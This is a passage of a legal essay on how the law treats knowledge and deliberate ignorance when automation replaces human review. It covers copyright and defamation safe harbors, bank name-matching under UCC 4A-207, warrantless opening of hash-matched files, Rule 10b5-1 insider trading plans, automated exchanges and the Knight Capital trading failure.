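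Record companies sued the video website Vimeo over videos that used their music, raising the question of whether its employees had learned too much by watching them. The Southern District of New York's *Capital Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* recounts how the trial judge sorted 199 of these videos in 2013. Vimeo won on 144 of them because no evidence showed that any employee had watched them. The other 55 remained in dispute.

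The record companies had also argued that Vimeo was willfully blind, meaning it had deliberately avoided learning of infringements. The trial judge rejected this argument for the unwatched videos, and the Second Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed. It added that an employee did not gain red flag knowledge merely by seeing part of a video that contained a recognizable song, because the employee might have watched for a few seconds for an unrelated reason and might know nothing about music licenses.

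Nine years later, the Second Circuit's *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025) settled the rest of the case in Vimeo's favor. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Second Circuit Clarifies When Content Moderation Risks DMCA Safe Harbor* notes that Vimeo's employees had "commented on, curated and otherwise interacted with hundreds of" the disputed videos. The court still required the record companies to prove that employees knew facts that made the infringement obvious. It also held that Vimeo had not exerted "substantial influence" over what users uploaded, so Vimeo lacked the kind of control that ends safe harbor protection.

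The Vimeo rulings make it much safer for a website's staff to look at what users post. The rulings disadvantage copyright owners, who can seldom prove red flag knowledge even when an employee has watched the video. In practice, they must find each video themselves and send a notice. Eric Goldman writes in *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years* that the red flag test has caused endless confusion and that the 2025 opinion may have increased it.

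### How Prodigy's moderators led to section 230

Defamation law had already penalized moderation in the 1990s. A newspaper publisher is responsible for a libel in its pages, while a bookseller is normally responsible only if it knows or has reason to know that a book contains one. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because another firm uploaded the daily newsletter at issue and CompuServe had no opportunity to read it first.

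Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a family service. It had guidelines for its discussion boards, software that screened messages for offensive words, and volunteer "board leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control the content of its boards.

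Prodigy's control consisted partly of software, so automation did not save it. What had protected CompuServe was that it made no attempt to check anything. Taken together, the two cases told an online service that it was safer to leave every message alone than to remove some and miss others. (Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Act. Under it, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. It also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. The committee report on the final bill named *Stratton Oakmont* as a decision that Congress meant to overrule.

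A year later, Kenneth Zeran argued that a service should still be liable, like a bookseller, once it knew about a defamatory message. Somebody had posted fake advertisements on AOL that listed his telephone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. He had told AOL, but the advertisements kept appearing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled against him. It reasoned that if notice created liability, a service that investigated its own boards would receive notice more often, and so would do better not to investigate.

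Section 230 thus removed the penalty for looking by making a service's knowledge irrelevant to its liability. A service can read a message, conclude that it is a lie and leave it online without owing the victim anything, which is a serious drawback of encouraging moderation this way. Congress did not extend the section to copyright, where knowledge still matters under section 512(c).

### European hosts and the limits of ignorance

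Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability if it does not know about illegal content and acts quickly once it does. In claims for damages, a host also loses the protection if it knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. The European Court of Justice also requires the host to be neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that eBay would lose the protection if it helped sellers to optimize or promote particular offers, since this would give it knowledge of the offers or control over them. The court added that a host could acquire such knowledge through its own investigations, a risk it could avoid by not investigating.

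Article 7 of the Digital Services Act partly removes that disincentive. A host does not lose its protection solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, if it does so diligently and in good faith. But when a moderator recognizes that a post is illegal, the host still gains knowledge of it and must remove it or risk liability. This is better for victims than section 230, but it gives hosts less encouragement to look.

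In *Russmedia* (2025), the court went further and took away the benefit of not knowing for at least some content. Russmedia runs a Romanian website for classified advertisements. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, which was nearly everything a rule based on knowledge would have required, but other websites had already copied it.

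The court held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR. Before publishing, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying by other sites. The safe harbor for hosts does not excuse a breach of these duties. Szpunar, the adviser in the Gemini case, had recommended that the court rule that a neutral marketplace need not check advertisements in advance.

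*Russmedia* concerned a marketplace that accepted anonymous advertisements and reserved broad rights to reuse them, so it does not settle what a social network must do. The duties the judgment imposes are also hard to carry out, because software can flag a telephone number next to a sexual offer, but somebody still has to find out who placed the advertisement. The judgment requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" without specifying which part a person must perform.

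### Banks that pay by number

A payment order usually gives the recipient's name and an account number. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that American states have enacted, covers orders in which the name and number identify different people. If the receiving bank does not know about the mismatch, it may pay by the number and need not check whether the name matches.

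The drafters wrote in their official comment that banks process most orders automatically, "without human reading of the payment order itself", and that a duty to compare names would destroy the benefits of automated payment. This argument made sense when comparing names required a clerk, but it became much weaker once computers could do it too.

Studco, a metal fabricator, lost nearly $560,000 under this rule. Criminals broke into its steel supplier's email system and sent Studco new bank details. The message contained several errors, but Studco did not call the supplier to confirm. It sent a series of payments to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The payments named the supplier as the recipient, but the account belonged to someone else.

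The credit union's software compared the names and recorded a warning that they differed, as it did for hundreds or thousands of other payments, but it alerted nobody and the staff did not routinely read the reports. A trial judge awarded Studco its loss, reasoning that the credit union would have discovered the mismatch if it had exercised reasonable care.

In *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, reversed that judgment and held that section 4A-207 requires actual knowledge. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trial judge had in effect asked whether the credit union "knew or should have known". A warning in an unread report could at most show what the credit union should have known. The US Supreme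 Court refused to hear the case in October 2025 (*U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

Studco has a respectable argument under another UCC provision. Section 1-202 treats an organization as knowing what would have reached the employee handling a transaction if the organization had used due diligence, which includes reasonable routines for passing on significant information. Studco could question whether a routine that leaves every mismatch warning unread is reasonable. But section 4A-207 expressly excuses a bank from comparing names, and a bank without that duty can hardly have a duty to read the comparisons its software makes.

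The result is still uncomfortable, because a bank that assigns someone to read the warnings may acquire actual knowledge and then can no longer rely on the number, whereas leaving them unread preserves the bank's protection. The law firm Katten titled its note on the ruling *The More You Know Can Hurt You*. Reading every warning would also be difficult, because software that compares names flags nicknames, abbreviations and married names too. A person who must clear a thousand of these in a morning may well miss an important one.

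For checks, the UCC handles automation differently, through its definition of ordinary care in section 3-103. If a thief forges a company's signature on several checks and the company fails to notice them on its statements, the company may have to bear part or all of the loss, depending on whether the bank was also careless. A bank that processes checks by machine can meet the standard of ordinary care without anyone looking at the signature, provided it followed its own procedures and these do not differ unreasonably from general banking practice.

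This test at least depends on how the bank works. A bank that ignored its own rule to inspect checks over a certain amount could not rely on the test. But the test mainly compares each bank with other banks, so if nearly all of them stop inspecting checks, a bank that never inspects them is exercising ordinary care.

European law once resembled section 4A-207 in that a bank generally met its duty by paying according to the account number. Since October 2025, a 2024 regulation on instant payments has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorizes a credit transfer in euros. The check is free and takes seconds. If the name nearly matches, the customer sees the account holder's real name. If it does not match, the customer sees a warning but may still go ahead. A bank that fails to provide the check may have to refund a payment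 that goes to the wrong person.

In Virginia, the software recorded its result in a report that nobody had a reason to open. The European system shows the result to the payer, who knows whom the payment is for, stands to lose the money and has only one warning to consider. No bank employee needs to review it. The United States has moved a little in this direction. Nacha, which sets the rules for the network that carried Studco's payments, now requires receiving banks to have risk-based procedures for spotting suspicious incoming payments, but section 4A-207 remains unchanged.

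### Files that software matched and nobody opened

American police normally need a warrant to open someone's private files. But the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so if a private company has already searched the files, police may repeat its search without a warrant as long as they go no further. Since about 2018, courts have disagreed about whether a search by software counts as that first search.

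The dispute arises from the way Google looks for images of child sexual abuse. A trained reviewer examines and classifies an image. Google's software then computes a *hash value*, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and adds it to a database. Nobody can reconstruct the image from the string. When a later upload has a matching hash, Google reports it to a national clearinghouse, which forwards it to the police. A reviewer sometimes opens the upload before Google reports it, but not always. Google sent 547,875 such reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

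Federal law does not require Google to scan for these images, but Google must report them once it has actual knowledge of them. A company could avoid the duty to report by never scanning. Google scans anyway because it has a strong business interest in keeping them off its services.

In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments that no employee had opened, with a code for each one's general type of content. A police officer opened them without a warrant and used detailed descriptions of what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's account and home. The court held that he had gone beyond Google's search, because he learned much more by looking at the attachments than he could from the codes. It compared the case to one from 1980, in which a private party had read the labels on boxes of obscene films without watching them, and the FBI needed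 a warrant to watch them. The court vacated Wilson's conviction.

The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024). It also rejected the argument that Maher lost his privacy because a Google reviewer had once seen the same image in another person's file. Maher could not have challenged a search of that person's file, so that search could not take away his own privacy.

In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit held that a user keeps an expectation of privacy in a file until somebody has visually inspected it. Nico Lowers had uploaded 156 files, all of which matched. A Google reviewer opened 31 of them, and a detective later opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant. Under the court's rule, the detective's mistake was to open files the reviewer had not opened.

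| Appeals court | May police open a matched but unopened file without a warrant? | What happened to the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (*Reddick*, 2018) and Sixth (*Miller*, 2020) | Yes, if the match is exact | It stood |
| Ninth Circuit (*Wilson*) | No | The court vacated it |
| Second Circuit (*Maher*) | No | It stood, because police had acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit (*Lowers*) | No | It stood, because the link to the later evidence was too remote |
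| D.C. Circuit (*Johnson*) | The court did not decide | It stood, because police had relied on a judge's advice |

In *Johnson*, a detective opened a few files and then applied for a warrant to look at them. The magistrate judge refused to sign it because he thought no warrant was necessary. The appeals court doubted this, partly because Google's video software also flags clips that someone has modified or mixed with innocent material. An inexact match is weaker evidence that a reviewer has ever seen the file's contents.

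The judges in *Lowers* were also troubled by how little anyone had proved about the software. The government told them the chance of a false match was less than one in 9.2 quintillion, then admitted that no expert had given evidence of this in the case. Google's affidavit mentioned "very similar" images as well as exact copies. If a reviewer had misclassified the original image, even perfect matching would repeat the mistake. In a 2024 case, Facebook reported images that turned out not to meet the legal definition, and an agent opened them without a warrant.

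Police face fewer obstacles when a person at the company has reviewed a file than when only software has. The extra burden is often small. San Diego's task force now gets a warrant before it opens a file that the company has not viewed. But a statement that software found a match may not, by itself, justify a warrant. The *Wilson* court thought that more information about Google's screening might have been enough, so evidence that the software works can sometimes substitute for human review.

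### Does a machine invade privacy?

Many people would rather have software scan their mail than have an employee read it. Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that a search should depend on "what information is exposed to human observation", not on how much data passes through a filter. Suppose police software checks a million accounts for one telephone number and reports a single match. On this view, the million accounts matter only as far as the result tells the police something about them. (It does tell them something, since they now know that the others did not match.)

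Judge Raymond Randolph, concurring in *Johnson*, compared Google's algorithm to a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs. The Supreme Court has held that a sniff is not a search, because it reveals only whether drugs are present. Randolph also thought that Google's terms of service had left Johnson with no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Fourth Circuit had rejected both arguments in *Lowers*. It pointed out that a dog gives only a yes or no, while a person who opens a file sees all of it, including private material if the match was wrong.

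The claim that a scan invades nobody's privacy can help either side. If Google's software exposed nothing, the police officer who opened the file was the first to intrude on the user's privacy. The government therefore had to argue in *Wilson* that the scan "equates to a full-color, high-definition view" of the images, but the court disagreed.

Critics of the human observation test worry more about scale. In *The Supreme Court Weighs How Much Google Surveillance Can Be Used* (Reader Supported News, 2026), Robyn Nicole Sanders argues that automation removes the practical limits on broad searches. An algorithm can read the papers of millions of people in seconds, which officers could never have done. Jones objected to the ruling on hidden beacons for a similar reason.

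The Supreme Court mostly left this question open in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a credit union, police obtained a warrant for Google's location records of all phones within 150 meters. Chatrie's lawyers wrote in their *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026) that the warrant made Google search tens of millions of accounts and exposed the locations of 19 people to the police. The Court held that police conduct a search when they acquire such records, even for a short period. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant had validly authorized each step, including the first pass through Google's database.

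Kerr's test explains well why a false match matters much more once somebody opens the file, but less well why people might object to a permanent scan of everything they store, even if it never flags them. Much depends on how narrow the filter is. A filter based on a database of known images picks out near copies of them, while one based on a circle on a map picks up anyone who happened to be nearby.

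### Making it safe to look

A party gains most from not looking when knowledge would create a duty, no other rule requires the party to find out, and somebody else bears the loss. 1st Advantage was in this position. Reading the warnings would have taken staff time and exposed it to claims over any that staff misjudged, while Studco bore the losses from warnings that nobody read. Neither section 4A-207 nor the safe harbor for hosts requires the automated process to be accurate, so neither assures other people that it works. *Infopaq*'s rule on temporary copies at least required the software to delete them.

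Courts have traditionally dealt with deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a party as knowing a fact if it suspected the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine applies to a manager who says "don't tell me what's in that folder". It rarely applies to a company that never set up a review, because such a company has no particular suspicion to avoid confirming. This is roughly why Vimeo won on the 144 unwatched videos.

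It works better to protect the party that looks, but the protection has to cover what it finds as well as the act of looking. Section 230 fully protects both but removes the duty to act, while Article 7 keeps that duty and so leaves some of the risk. A compromise would be to give a company a fixed period to deal with whatever its reviewers find, and to excuse honest misjudgments during that time. Section 512(c) comes close by requiring prompt removal, though it sets no number of days.

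The European payment rule avoids the problem by making the check compulsory, so a bank gains nothing by not looking. This suits payments because software can easily compare two names and the payer can usually resolve a mismatch by phone. *Russmedia* imposes a similar duty where checking is much harder, and a website may respond by refusing lawful advertisements it cannot verify. Even the payment check works only if the customer pays attention to the warning. Studco overlooked the errors in the criminals' email and might have clicked past a warning too.

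## Trading by instructions fixed in advance

A chief executive can hardly avoid knowing how the company is doing, unlike a bank, which can arrange not to know whether the names on its payments match. This knowledge makes it hard for executives to sell their shares, which often make up much of their pay. American law forbids company insiders to trade on *material nonpublic information*, meaning unpublished facts that matter to investors, such as poor sales figures due out next week. An executive who waited to sell until they had no such information might never be able to sell.

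The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to deal with this problem. According to the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), federal appeals courts had disagreed about how closely a trade must be connected with inside information to be illegal. Under the rule, the insider only has to be *aware* of the information when trading. On its own, this test would make an executive liable if she ordered a sale in January, heard bad news in March and the sale went through in April. The rule therefore adds a defense for executives who made the decision before they knew the news and could not change it afterwards. The defense works much like a safe harbor, except that the executive must prove that the trade met the conditions.

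### How a trading plan protects an executive

The conditions appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. In outline, there are three:

1. Before learning the information, the executive signs a binding contract to trade, instructs someone else to trade, or adopts a written plan.
2. The contract, instruction or plan leaves the executive no later choice about the trade.
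3. The trade follows the arrangement. An executive who alters the amount, price or timing loses the protection, as does one who makes a second trade to offset the first.

The rule offers three ways to meet the second condition. The arrangement can state the terms outright, such as "sell 1,000 shares at the market price on the first Monday of each month". It can instead contain "a written formula or algorithm, or computer program" that determines the amount, price and date. A plan might sell 100 shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds 50 on the last Friday of the month. Anyone with the plan and a list of past prices could check whether the broker sold the right number. (Whether a learned model could serve as the algorithm is a harder question.)

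The third way is to hand the decision to someone else, such as a broker who chooses the day of each sale. The executive may know inside information when the trades happen, as long as they have no influence over "how, when, or whether" to trade and the person who decides doesn't know that information.

Firms have a related defense, also based on ignorance. A bank whose lending department knows a client's secrets may still trade the client's shares if the employee who decided to trade did not know them and the bank had reasonable procedures to prevent insider trading.

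The rule treats a human broker with strict orders, such as to sell 1,000 shares every first Monday, no worse than a computer. The defense depends on whether the executive kept any choice over the trade. Gibson Dunn's *April 2025 10b5-1 C&DI Updates* (2025) reproduces SEC staff's answers to a series of hypothetical cases. In one, an executive buys an option to sell 10,000 shares at a fixed price at any time in the next year. Buying the option without inside information does not protect a later decision to exercise it, because the executive still chooses when to do so. The defense would be available if the executive had told a broker, when buying the option, to exercise it on its last day, provided that was profitable.

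In another case, an executive borrows from a broker against shares, and the broker sells some of them after the price falls. The defense fails because the executive could have stopped the sale by depositing more shares or cash. Doing nothing was therefore a choice, as it was for the manager with a cancel button.

The staff also rejected a share buyback plan that used a fixed formula. The company's broker would buy a set total of shares on the open market, minus any shares the company disclosed it had bought privately. The company therefore controlled one of the formula's inputs, and could have reduced the broker's purchases by buying shares privately while it knew inside information.

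The staff were more lenient about a plan that requires an executive to place the same order herself at the end of every month, to sell 10,000 shares at $20 or more. The defense can apply even if she knows inside information when she places the order, provided that the plan fixed the dates and the broker must sell as soon as a buyer appears. The plan leaves her no discretion over the orders, but she could pretend to forget one in a month when she knows that good news is coming.

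### What the right to cancel is worth

The defense rests on precommitment, which means giving up a choice in advance so that others can rely on the outcome. Investors who buy from an executive who has committed to a sale need not worry about what the executive knows, because that knowledge cannot affect whether the sale happens. But an executive can cancel a trading plan at any time, even while aware of inside information.

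Suppose a company's shares cost 50, and private news will soon move the price to 60 or 40 with equal chance. An executive's plan will sell one share before the news comes out. The executive learns the news before the sale.

| The private news | A bound seller receives | A seller who can cancel receives |
|---|---|---|
| Good (the price will rise to 60) | 50 | 60, by cancelling and selling after the news |
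| Bad (the price will fall to 40) | 50 | 50, by letting the plan run |
| Average | 50 | 55 |

The extra 5 comes from the buyers. Someone who buys from the bound seller pays 50 for a share that will be worth 60 or 40, and breaks even on average. The other seller sells only when the share is about to fall, so the buyer loses 10 each time.

An executive with no plan, who illegally sold on the bad news and waited on the good, would also average 55. For these planned sales, the right to cancel is therefore worth as much as illegal insider trading. The law still bars the executive from selling additional shares on the bad news. Other promises that their makers can withdraw, including some safety commitments by AI companies, have a similar weakness.

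Cancelling a trading plan on the basis of inside information is not in itself illegal. SEC staff reason that the law applies to fraud in connection with a purchase or sale, and cancelling a plan results in neither, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Publishes Updated Interpretive Guidance On Rule 10b5-1 Trading Plans*. *Insider Abstention and Rule 10b5-1 Plans* (2023) identifies such cancellations as a significant problem that the SEC's latest reforms did not fix.

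Cancelling a plan may suggest that the executive never meant to follow it in good faith, and the executive could then lose the defense for sales already made. But executives may also cancel for innocent reasons, such as a change in their finances, and fewer would adopt a plan they could never cancel.

A plan with this weakness may still be better than none. *Cancellable Insider Trading Plans* (Lenkey, 2019) mathematically models an executive who chooses a plan knowing it can be cancelled. In the model, the rule generally benefits both the executive and outside investors, as long as the executive stands to learn enough that outsiders don't know. Because the executive schedules trades before learning this information, outsiders face less risk of trading with someone better informed. This result supports having the rule but doesn't justify every feature of it.

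### Evidence of abuse

If executives planned their sales without inside information, share prices should not, on average, move unusually afterwards. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that sales under plans systematically came after good company performance and before bad. An early draft, which *BusinessWeek* reported on in 2006, covered 3,426 executives at 1,241 companies. Their planned trades beat the market by about 6 percent over six months, compared with 1.9 percent for colleagues who traded without plans and so lacked the legal defense that plans provide.

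The study could not easily show how executives did it, because they did not have to publish their plans. The most detailed records were forms that executives filed before selling restricted stock, which they often receive as pay. Nearly all the forms arrived by post, and the SEC destroyed them after 90 days. For *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) bought scanned copies from a company that had sent couriers to the SEC's reading room. The forms covered 20,595 plans and sales of $105.3 billion between January 2016 and May 2020.

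The researchers compared each company's shares with those of its industry over the six months after a plan's first sale.

| Time from adopting the plan to the first sale | Share of plans | Average later return, relative to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | About 14% | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days | About 25% | −1.5% |
| Over 60 days | About 61% | No sign of avoided losses |

About 1 percent of plans made their first sale on the day the executive adopted them. Roughly half of all plans covered only a single sale, and when that sale came soon after adoption, the shares then trailed their industry by 4 percent. In 38 percent of cases, the executive adopted a plan and sold before the company announced that quarter's earnings, when senior managers usually have a good idea of the results.

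Larcker and colleagues warn that these averages cannot show that any particular executive broke the law. But the pattern suggests that the first condition is the weak one. Some executives may have already known bad news when they wrote their instructions, even if brokers then followed those instructions perfectly. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), however, found that planned sales were generally less well timed to exploit private information than insiders' other sales.

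### The 2022 reforms and the Peizer case

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the conditions:

- Directors and officers must wait before the first sale. The wait lasts 90 days, or until two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other people must wait 30 days, but the company itself need not wait.
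- Directors and officers must certify in the plan that they know no inside information and are acting in good faith.
- Everyone must act in good faith for the whole life of the plan and not only when adopting it.
- Apart from the company, nobody may generally have more than one plan at a time for trades on the open market, or adopt more than one single-sale plan in twelve months.
- Any change to the amount, price or timing ends the plan and starts a new one, with a new wait.

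Companies must also disclose in their quarterly and annual reports when directors or officers adopt or end plans.

The waiting period makes inside information less useful if the executive already has it when adopting the plan. Suppose the executive in the example knows then whether the news is good or bad. If the news comes out during the wait, the shares sell under the plan at 60 or 40, the same price other sellers get, and the executive gains nothing from having known. The protection is weaker when the information will stay secret for longer, as when a drug trial is going badly but its results won't be published for a year. A waiting period is also much easier to enforce than a ban on adopting plans with inside knowledge, since it is easier for a court to count days than to infer what somebody knew.

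The limit on multiple plans is meant to keep executives from using cancellations to choose when they sell. Without the limit, an executive could set up four plans, each selling at a different time, wait to see how events turned out, and then cancel the three with the worst timing.

The case of Terren Peizer, chairman and chief executive of the health care company Ontrak, shows how hard it is to prove what a trader knew. The government accused him of adopting two trading plans in 2021 while he knew that Ontrak might lose a major customer. According to Willkie (2026), he allegedly adopted the second plan minutes after the company's chief negotiator told him the customer would probably leave. The customer left six days later, and Ontrak's shares fell by more than 44 percent. Peizer had sold almost $20 million of shares under the plans, and the government calculated that he had avoided more than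 $12.7 million in losses.

His lawyers replied that he had disclosed the plans to Ontrak and that its managers, including the officer responsible for insider trading compliance, had approved them (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). A jury nevertheless convicted him of securities fraud and insider trading in June 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison a year later. The Justice Department described the case as the first insider trading prosecution based entirely on such plans (*Former Chairman and CEO of Publicly Traded Health Care Company Sentenced*). Peizer appealed, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2026. His law firm, King & Spalding (2026), announced in March that it had secured the case's dismissal.

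Peizer's conviction depended on what he knew when he gave his instructions, and he was convicted despite the approval of Ontrak's compliance officer. The 2022 conditions came too late to apply to him, but under them the defense would have failed without any inquiry into his state of mind, because he began selling within days. If he had waited 90 days after adopting the second plan, the customer would already have left and the price would have fallen.

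### Trading since the reforms

In *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers between 2021 and 2024. Among planned sales with a disclosed adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 percent to 1.7 percent. Some of the remaining early sales came from older plans that the new conditions did not cover. Many sellers now wait between 90 and 120 days, little longer than the rule requires.

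Planned sales also became less well timed. Before the reforms, share prices tended to rise until a planned sale and then fall. After the reforms, this pattern largely disappeared, and returns in the 30 days following a planned sale were 1.9 percentage points higher. Sellers were 3.4 percentage points less likely to sell ahead of disappointing earnings.

These results on timing are less certain than the change in waiting times. Share prices fell sharply in 2022 and then recovered, so sales before the reforms might have looked better timed than they were. The researchers therefore compared them with insiders' unplanned sales. The timing of unplanned sales improved too, but by less. When the researchers extended the data back to 2006, the difference between planned and unplanned sales became much smaller. The government also charged Peizer in March 2023, just as the new conditions took effect,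 which may have frightened other executives.

After the reforms, planned sales fell only from 52.5 to 50.3 percent of the total, although critics had predicted that executives would give up plans and sell without them. Insiders who had previously sold soon after adopting a plan cut their planned sales more than others did. They did not make many more unplanned sales, though those they made still showed signs of good timing. The reforms may also have hurt other investors. At the companies most affected, share prices became slightly less efficient by a measure that compares their movements over shorter and longer intervals, perhaps because investors now learn less from insiders' sales.

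Insiders could still cancel their plans after the reforms. Kim and colleagues found 311 cases between 2023 and 2025 in which an insider ended a plan early, excluding cases where the insider left the company or promptly replaced the plan. The company's shares beat the market by an average of 4.5 percent over the next 60 days, and by 10.7 percent over 180 days in the smaller number of cases with data for that period. We would expect this from the example with prices of 60 and 40. Jagolinzer found a similar rise after earlier cancellations, but those insiders had announced them voluntarily, so investors might have bought shares because of the announcement. That explanation hardly works for the newer cases, because companies took 82 days on average to disclose them.

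The researchers had no comparable records from before the reforms, so they could not tell whether cancellations had become more or less common. They also did not know why each insider cancelled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini had told the SEC that some officers cancel a sale at a very favorable price to avoid looking as if they had planned it. This might explain why shares rose before the cancellations, but it is a weaker explanation for why they kept rising afterward.

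Faster disclosure might discourage insiders from abusing the right to cancel their trading plans. The same reforms required insiders to report gifts of shares within two business days, when previously they could wait until after the end of the financial year. Some had apparently used the delay to backdate gifts to a day when the share price was higher, which raised their tax deduction. After the change, the average delay fell from 55 days to 5, and prices no longer dropped after the dates of large gifts. Opponents of immediate disclosure for cancelled plans argued that it could reveal a coming merger to sophisticated investors. A simpler remedy would be to make cancellations take effect only after a waiting period, by which time the news behind them would often be public.

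### Markets that match orders by fixed rules

Rule 10b5-1 limits a trader's choices, while other rules concern how the marketplace decides whose order to fill and at what price.

Under a 1998 SEC rule, a system is an exchange if it brings together the orders of many buyers and sellers and uses "established, non-discretionary methods" to match them. A typical method fills the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the one that arrived earliest. A broker who telephones several clients and decides who will be offered a block of shares is not running an exchange, because the broker uses judgment.

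Here, a venue that gives up discretion faces more regulation. An exchange must register with the SEC and submit its rules for review, unless it qualifies for lighter regulation as an alternative trading system. It makes sense to treat exchanges differently from brokers because an exchange's customers rely on its matching rules, which a regulator can inspect in advance. A broker's client relies on the broker's judgment, so the law imposes duties on how the broker uses it.

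European law makes the same distinction but regulates both sides of it. Stock exchanges and "multilateral trading facilities" must match orders by non-discretionary rules. The operator of an "organised trading facility" must instead exercise discretion, for instance over whether to match two orders, but may handle only bonds, derivatives and a few similar products. Many of these products trade rarely and in large amounts, and a skilled intermediary may find a buyer when no buy orders are waiting.

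For American shares, the SEC went further and gave automatic markets a direct advantage. Under the order protection rule in its Regulation NMS of 2005, a market must have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than another market is displaying. But the rule protects only an *automated* quotation, one where the market immediately and automatically fills an incoming order at the quoted price, cancels any part it cannot fill, reports the result and updates the display. If an electronic market offers a share at 50.00 and a trader on an exchange floor offers one by hand at 49.99, another market may sell at 50.00 and ignore the cheaper manual offer.

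The reason to ignore the better price is that a person who has several seconds to respond can watch which way the market moves before filling the order. This is similar to the executive's right to cancel, on a smaller scale. The buyer may find that the 49.99 share was available only if its price was about to drop.

The New York Stock Exchange automated much more of its trading in 2006 and 2007, taking discretion away from floor traders. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality*, found that the time to execute an order at the market price fell from ten seconds to less than one. Prices became more accurate and quotations more dependable, but it cost more to trade immediately, because those who posted offers charged for the risk of dealing with faster and better-informed customers.

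In 2016 the SEC accepted that a market could deliberately delay orders and still have automated quotations, provided the delay was too short to defeat the purpose of the order protection rule. It approved the exchange IEX, which delayed orders by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. A uniform delay leaves nobody at the exchange any discretion. Some market participants now question the order protection rule, and the SEC held a public discussion of the rule's future in September 2025.

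Cryptocurrency markets can run almost entirely without an operator. Some use a *decentralized protocol*, a program on a shared computer network that exchanges assets by formula, with nobody quoting prices or able to refuse a trade. In a common design, the program holds a pool of tokens and a pool of dollars (actually digital substitutes for dollars) and keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If it holds 100 tokens and 10,000 dollars, the product is 1,000,000. If a customer buys 10 tokens, 90 remain, so the dollar pool must grow to 1,000,000 ÷ 90, or about 11,111. The customer therefore pays about 1,111 dollars, before fees.

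The CLARITY Act, a digital-assets bill that the US House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would treat such protocols favorably. The House version covers a system that carries out trades by a "predetermined and non-discretionary" automated rule or algorithm, without anyone else taking control of the customer's assets. Publishing or maintaining the software would not by itself require a person to register as an exchange or broker, although the bans on fraud and manipulation would still apply. Non-discretionary matching, which helps make a system an exchange under the 1998 rule, would therefore help exempt a protocol from exchange regulation under the bill.

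The bill's drafters evidently saw that somebody could change a fixed program, so they excluded any system that one person, or a group acting together, has the authority to control or materially alter. This test of automation is stricter than the one the court applied in *Infopaq*, where nobody asked who could reset the timer. It will be hard to apply to protocols whose users vote on changes, if a handful of large holders usually decide the vote. Locking a program completely would also prevent anyone from repairing its errors.

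### Automatic limits with people watching

On August 1, 2012, a faulty software installation caused Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, to send orders to the market over and over. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that handled its orders, and no second person checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. The eighth server still contained that function, and the setting switched it on again. It kept sending orders because an earlier change to the program had disconnected the counter that should have stopped it.

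In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $170,000 a second. No trader at Knight had decided to make these trades. The servers made them by following their instructions.

People at Knight had chances to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, employees tried to fix the problem without a written procedure for such an emergency. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and these began making the same error. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.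 The SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking a 2010 rule that already required automatic limits.

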